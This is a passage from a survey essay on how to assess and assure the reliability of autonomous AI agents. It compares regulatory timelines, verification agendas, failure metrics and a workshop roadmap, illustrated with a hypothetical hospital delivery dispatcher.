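Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions and, if a system keeps learning in use, limit the risk that its own biased outputs influence what it learns. The Act doesn't define "appropriate" with a number. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, providers may assess their own compliance, which isn't certification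 in Fisher and colleagues' sense.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include triaging emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Carrying medicines between floors is not on the list, but a robot that does this could still be high-risk under the product rules.

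The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary risk management framework for AI that covers governance, context, measurement and the response to risks. In 2026 NIST added a first public draft on testing and evaluation, called TEVV-Athlon. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, the draft has four stages: stating objectives, building evaluations for the particular context, taking measurements, and questioning the resulting evidence. At the last stage, the hospital might discover that all its late deliveries went to one ward, a pattern that would not be visible in the overall rate.

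Participants in the workshop that Farrell and colleagues describe expected regulators to move slowly. Their roadmap puts standard templates for evidence within ten years, reusable patterns for assurance cases ten to twenty years away, and broad regulatory acceptance of autonomous systems more than twenty years away.

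## Whether existing methods need extending or replacing

How soon regulators accept autonomous systems depends partly on how many of their existing methods engineers can keep. The organisers of the 2019 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl thought incremental improvements would not be enough, and called for "step changes" in how people specify, build, test and verify these systems. Topcu and colleagues agreed in 2020, asking for "a major re-think" of assurance rather than attempts to reuse existing practices.

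More recent work tends to favor adapting existing methods over replacing them. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Rong Pan, Yili Hong and Min Xie hold that the established methods still apply once engineers reinterpret stress, repair and exposure. Barke and Murali want to adapt methods from programming-language research rather than reinvent them. Rabanser and colleagues borrow their dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, and want developers to treat reliability as a separate axis of progress.

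| Agenda | Object of study | What counts as failure | Evidence it accepts | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl organisers | Autonomous systems, viewed as systems of agents | Not doing "the right thing", even when objectives conflict | Demonstrations, including proofs, that could persuade regulators and the public | Clarifying the problem and its properties |
| Pan, Hong and Xie | The deployed system, including its data, tools, memory and human overseers | Wrong outcomes and unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions | Tests before release, then field records that include the amount of use | A written reliability case, before the system gets more autonomy |
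| Barke and Murali | The agent as a program spread across prompts, tools and memory | A run whose event log violates a specification | Checks of prompts and tools before a run, and monitoring during it | Specifications |
| Rabanser and colleagues | The agent's measured behaviour | Inconsistent results, fragility, misplaced confidence or broken rules | Repeated runs of the same tasks under varied conditions | Benchmarks that repeat and vary their tasks |

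### How much of the dispute is about words?

Neither side says how large an improvement has to be to count as a step change. They also have different "existing methods" in mind. The Dagstuhl organisers meant software engineering and verification, which have to deal with everything a system might do. Pan, Hong and Xie meant mainly the statistics of failure, which never required a list of possible behaviours. One can consistently believe that no existing method can prove a care robot reliable and that existing statistics can estimate how often it fails.

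The practical proposals also differ less than the slogans do. Pan, Hong and Xie write that AI systems urgently need new measurements and safety guardrails. The Dagstuhl group that wanted to derive requirements from human licences expected to check those requirements by formal verification, an existing technique. Farrell and colleagues also call for a "step change", but in understanding and applying verification techniques.

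Topcu and colleagues, whose disagreement with Pan, Hong and Xie is more substantial, asked for new kinds of specification, new abstractions and new verification algorithms because they thought autonomous systems were more complex than any system for which engineers had established assurance practices. Whether they were right depends on which of the five premises of classical reliability has failed.

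### Where the old methods still work

Random behaviour causes the least trouble because the classical formulas already describe chance. Reinterpreting stress for AI is harder. A manufacturer can test a chip at a high temperature and use a known relation between temperature and ageing to convert the result to normal use. If the heat speeds up ageing 50 times, 1,000 hours of testing represent 50,000 hours of normal use. Pan, Hong and Xie's equivalents for AI include rewording requests, corrupting an agent's memory and injecting tool faults, but no known law relates failures under these stresses to failures in normal use.

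Suppose testers give the invented hospital's dispatcher 200 orders with contradictory notes, and it mishandles 20. If 1 real order in 1,000 contains such a note, these notes cause a failure on about 1 order in 10,000. If nobody knows how common such notes are, the test shows that the dispatcher has a weakness but not how often it will fail in use. Pan, Hong and Xie mostly claim no more than this. They want accelerated tests to show how a system degrades and whether it recovers.

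Exposure, the amount of use over which engineers count failures, also changes its meaning. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls. A car can't make itself look more reliable by driving extra miles to the same address, but an agent partly chooses how many tool calls it makes. Consider two versions of the dispatcher, each handling 500 orders:

| | Tool calls | Failures | Failures per 1,000 calls | Failures per 100 orders |
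|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5,000 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New version | 10,000 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The new version is better by one measure and much worse by the other. The wards care about orders, so the hospital should count failures per order. The statistical method still works, but someone has to choose the right unit before using it.

Treating updates as repairs works as long as there are distinct versions to test. Barke and Murali point out that an agent may revise its memory, plans or instructions during a run, so there may be no fixed version to test. They would still analyse as much as possible in advance. For an agent that issues refunds, a checker could work out which states the agent might reach, deliberately including some that it can't, and warn if any path leads to a refund before the shop has received the returned item. The warning is about how developers have configured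 the agent, so it doesn't require a failed run.

The problem is worse when a program assembles the team of agents. *Meta-Agent* (2026) observes that current methods mostly verify fixed or existing agent structures. It proposes checking the agents' specifications, tools and dependencies while the program is building the team, and rebuilding the parts that fail. This is still ordinary verification, but it has to happen each time a new team forms.

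### Where they run out

Classical engineers do have methods for parts whose failures are related. Pan, Hong and Xie describe a simulation in which researchers injected errors into a car's perception modules. The researchers modelled each module's error rate as

λ_m(t) = λ⁰_m(t) + Σ λ_m,n(t)

where the first term on the right is the module's own rate and the sum adds the errors that earlier errors in other modules trigger. Models that treated the modules as independent fitted the data less well. If a positioning module makes 0.1 errors an hour by itself and errors elsewhere trigger another 0.3, perfecting the positioning module would remove only a quarter of its errors.

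This kind of model could describe a dispatcher whose errors spread to its robots. It doesn't help with the two robots that wait for each other in a corridor, because neither has made an error that could trigger another. Engineers first need to specify how the pair should behave, which is a problem for logic and design. They can then use statistics to estimate how often the pair violates that specification.

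The definition of failure is the biggest obstacle. The other two broken assumptions Barke and Murali identify are that the basic terms in a specification have definite truth values, and that there is one proper way to translate a run into a log. The first fails when a fallible model decides whether food is rotten, and the second when two testers record the same handoff differently. Pan, Hong and Xie's growth models need a count of failures over time. If one tester counts none and another counts 30, the models will fit both histories without showing which is right.

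The Dagstuhl organisers were therefore right that specification needs new methods, especially for groups of agents. Pan, Hong and Xie are right about most of the work that comes after someone has defined failure. The organisers also made the stronger claim that testing and verification need step changes. That claim has held up less well, because much of the useful work on language-model agents adapts monitors, repeated trials and access permissions that engineers already had.

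### What each agenda leaves to somebody else

Each agenda takes over a hard part from another field, which makes it seem more complete than it is. The metrics from Rabanser and colleagues require tasks with correct answers and a list of rules that agents must not break. They can't reveal that a benchmark rewards the wrong behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that developers could also raise the scores without fixing the underlying weaknesses.

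Barke and Murali mainly address failures they can define as computational problems, such as leaked secrets and broken permissions. They set aside many social harms, including graphic images whose meaning depends on the culture. Rules that limit a probability also need someone to estimate it from data. To find missing specifications, they propose a program that could suggest new rules from failed runs, documentation and people's feedback. They don't treat these suggestions as correct until someone has reviewed them.

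Pan, Hong and Xie ask for a definition of failure at the start, and the main unmet need they identify is data. They say researchers are held back by a lack of measurement infrastructure, not by the lack of another taxonomy. Existing registries of agent incidents help people find similar cases, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't record how much the agents were used. An engineer who finds reports of 40 deleted databases can't tell whether they came from 1,000 deployments or a million.

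The Dagstuhl group on learning needed a trusted model of the world, which some fields have but driving lacked. All four agendas also depend on someone outside computer science to decide what a good outcome is. In the hypothetical hospital, the pharmacist and the nurses would have to decide, and none of the agendas includes a method for settling a disagreement between them.

### The roadmap from the 2024 workshop

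At the workshop that Farrell and colleagues report on, organisers gave three groups of participants a blank roadmap and asked what the future should look like, how the field would get there and what the milestones were. They published the combined answers in June 2026, two years later. The deliverables are:

| Within 10 years | In 10 to 20 years | After more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark case studies | Languages for stating what each component assumes and guarantees | Systems that monitor and verify themselves |
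| Standard terminology | Automatic generation of monitors from specifications | Broad regulatory acceptance |
| Standard scoring rubrics | Reusable patterns for assurance cases | Certified systems that combine neural networks with explicit reasoning |
| Templates for evidence | Tools that work together | |

The first technical milestone is to combine BDI agents with the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop used in self-adaptive systems. Later milestones include fully verified combinations of learned and symbolic AI, a shared framework for specifications, and a verified robotics framework with mature tools. The participants expected these to build public trust and eventually lead to systems that check their own behaviour while they run.

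Formal-methods researchers need industry-scale problems, which agent and robotics researchers can supply as benchmark case studies. In return, the agent and robotics researchers could get tools they didn't know about. Farrell and colleagues add that choosing a case study is itself a research problem, because a good one has to be realistic but also structured enough to compare methods on.

However, the exchange leaves gaps that neither community would fill. None of the eleven deliverables is a repository of field failures, which Pan, Hong and Xie consider the most important missing resource. The workshop classified machine learning as "not central" to eight of its eleven case studies. The roadmap mentions concerns about the energy use of large language models but does not treat them as agents to verify.

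The roadmap is also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Standard terminology could take up to ten years, whereas the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were all released within 24 months. Farrell and colleagues describe the list as a starting point and say that the roadmap needs more clearly defined deliverables. Criteria for deciding when a milestone has been reached would also help. "Mature tool support", for example, could mean that one company uses a tool or that a regulator accepts its output.

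### Have the four questions from 2019 been answered?

The clearest measurable progress has been in learning. Researchers now enter tools in the Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which collects benchmark problems and compares how well the tools solve them. Farrell and colleagues say that results about a network in isolation are still hard to turn into guarantees about a whole system. For driving, the best evidence has instead come from Waymo's crash record, which supports a claim about safety without a trusted model of the road.

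Researchers have methods for identifying required properties but no standard test of how many important ones these methods miss. Fisher and colleagues turned the licensing idea into a process, and others have developed ways to write and check social and ethical requirements. In 2020 Topcu and colleagues called the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. In 2026 Farrell and colleagues still gave "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example of a property that is difficult to define for a learning system.

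Progress on interaction with people is narrower. Newer language models state their confidence more accurately than older ones, which is one measurable part of the truthfulness that the 2019 group wanted. There is no comparable series of measurements of whether agents keep promises or tell people when a plan has changed. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

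Systems of several agents are the hardest to judge. Researchers can now measure how often agents fail together, how errors spread between them and how much is lost when one agent hands work to another. The 2019 summary had no figures for any of these. But most of the measurements date from 2025 and 2026, so there is no earlier baseline for judging whether teams of agents have become more reliable.

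Languages for stating collective properties are also unevenly developed. Barke and Murali found that recent work on agents includes rules that stop a helper agent from having more permissions than its parent. They describe the requirement that cooperating agents share knowledge of a plan as their own speculation, although logicians have studied such knowledge for decades. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) still lists as open questions how to assign roles without needless overlap and how to combine conflicting assessments of reliability. The 2019 group's question about what "collectively reliable" means has several possible answers, but the field has not agreed on one.

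### Is this just systems engineering?

A sceptic could say that none of this is unique to autonomous agents. Engineers of railways and power stations also deal with vague requirements, parts from different suppliers, changing conditions and failures that spread. Farrell and colleagues partly concede this, saying many of their challenges apply to conventional systems and some of their advice matches long-standing systems engineering practice. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* similarly compares redundancy among language-model agents to classical fault tolerance.

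Farrell and colleagues reply that the same problems matter more when a system makes decisions with little or no human oversight. The difference is only one of degree, but it can be large. Suppose the hospital's written rules don't cover 2 per cent of deliveries. If porters use good judgement on 95 per cent of those, 1 delivery in 1,000 goes wrong, but if robots choose well only half the time, 1 in 100 does. The same gap in the rules then leads to ten times as many failures, which gives the hospital a much stronger reason to close it.

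Another reply, in *The Semi-Executable Stack* (2026), is that unreliable agents make software engineering more important, because verification, monitoring and oversight become central to it. This is a reasonable account of where the work will go, but it isn't evidence that the work will succeed, so a sceptic could accept it.

The sceptic's better argument is that hospitals already run on workers who break Barke and Murali's three assumptions. Porters change their plans during a shift, disagree about what is "urgent" and describe the same incident differently. Hospitals cope through training, licences and supervision, and the Dagstuhl group tried to borrow from that experience when it used human licences.

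But those methods rely on facts about people that may not hold for agents. Robots running the same model may all misread the same notice, whereas porters who took the same course will still misread different ones. A supplier can also replace the model behind every robot overnight, while a porter changes little in the month after passing an exam.
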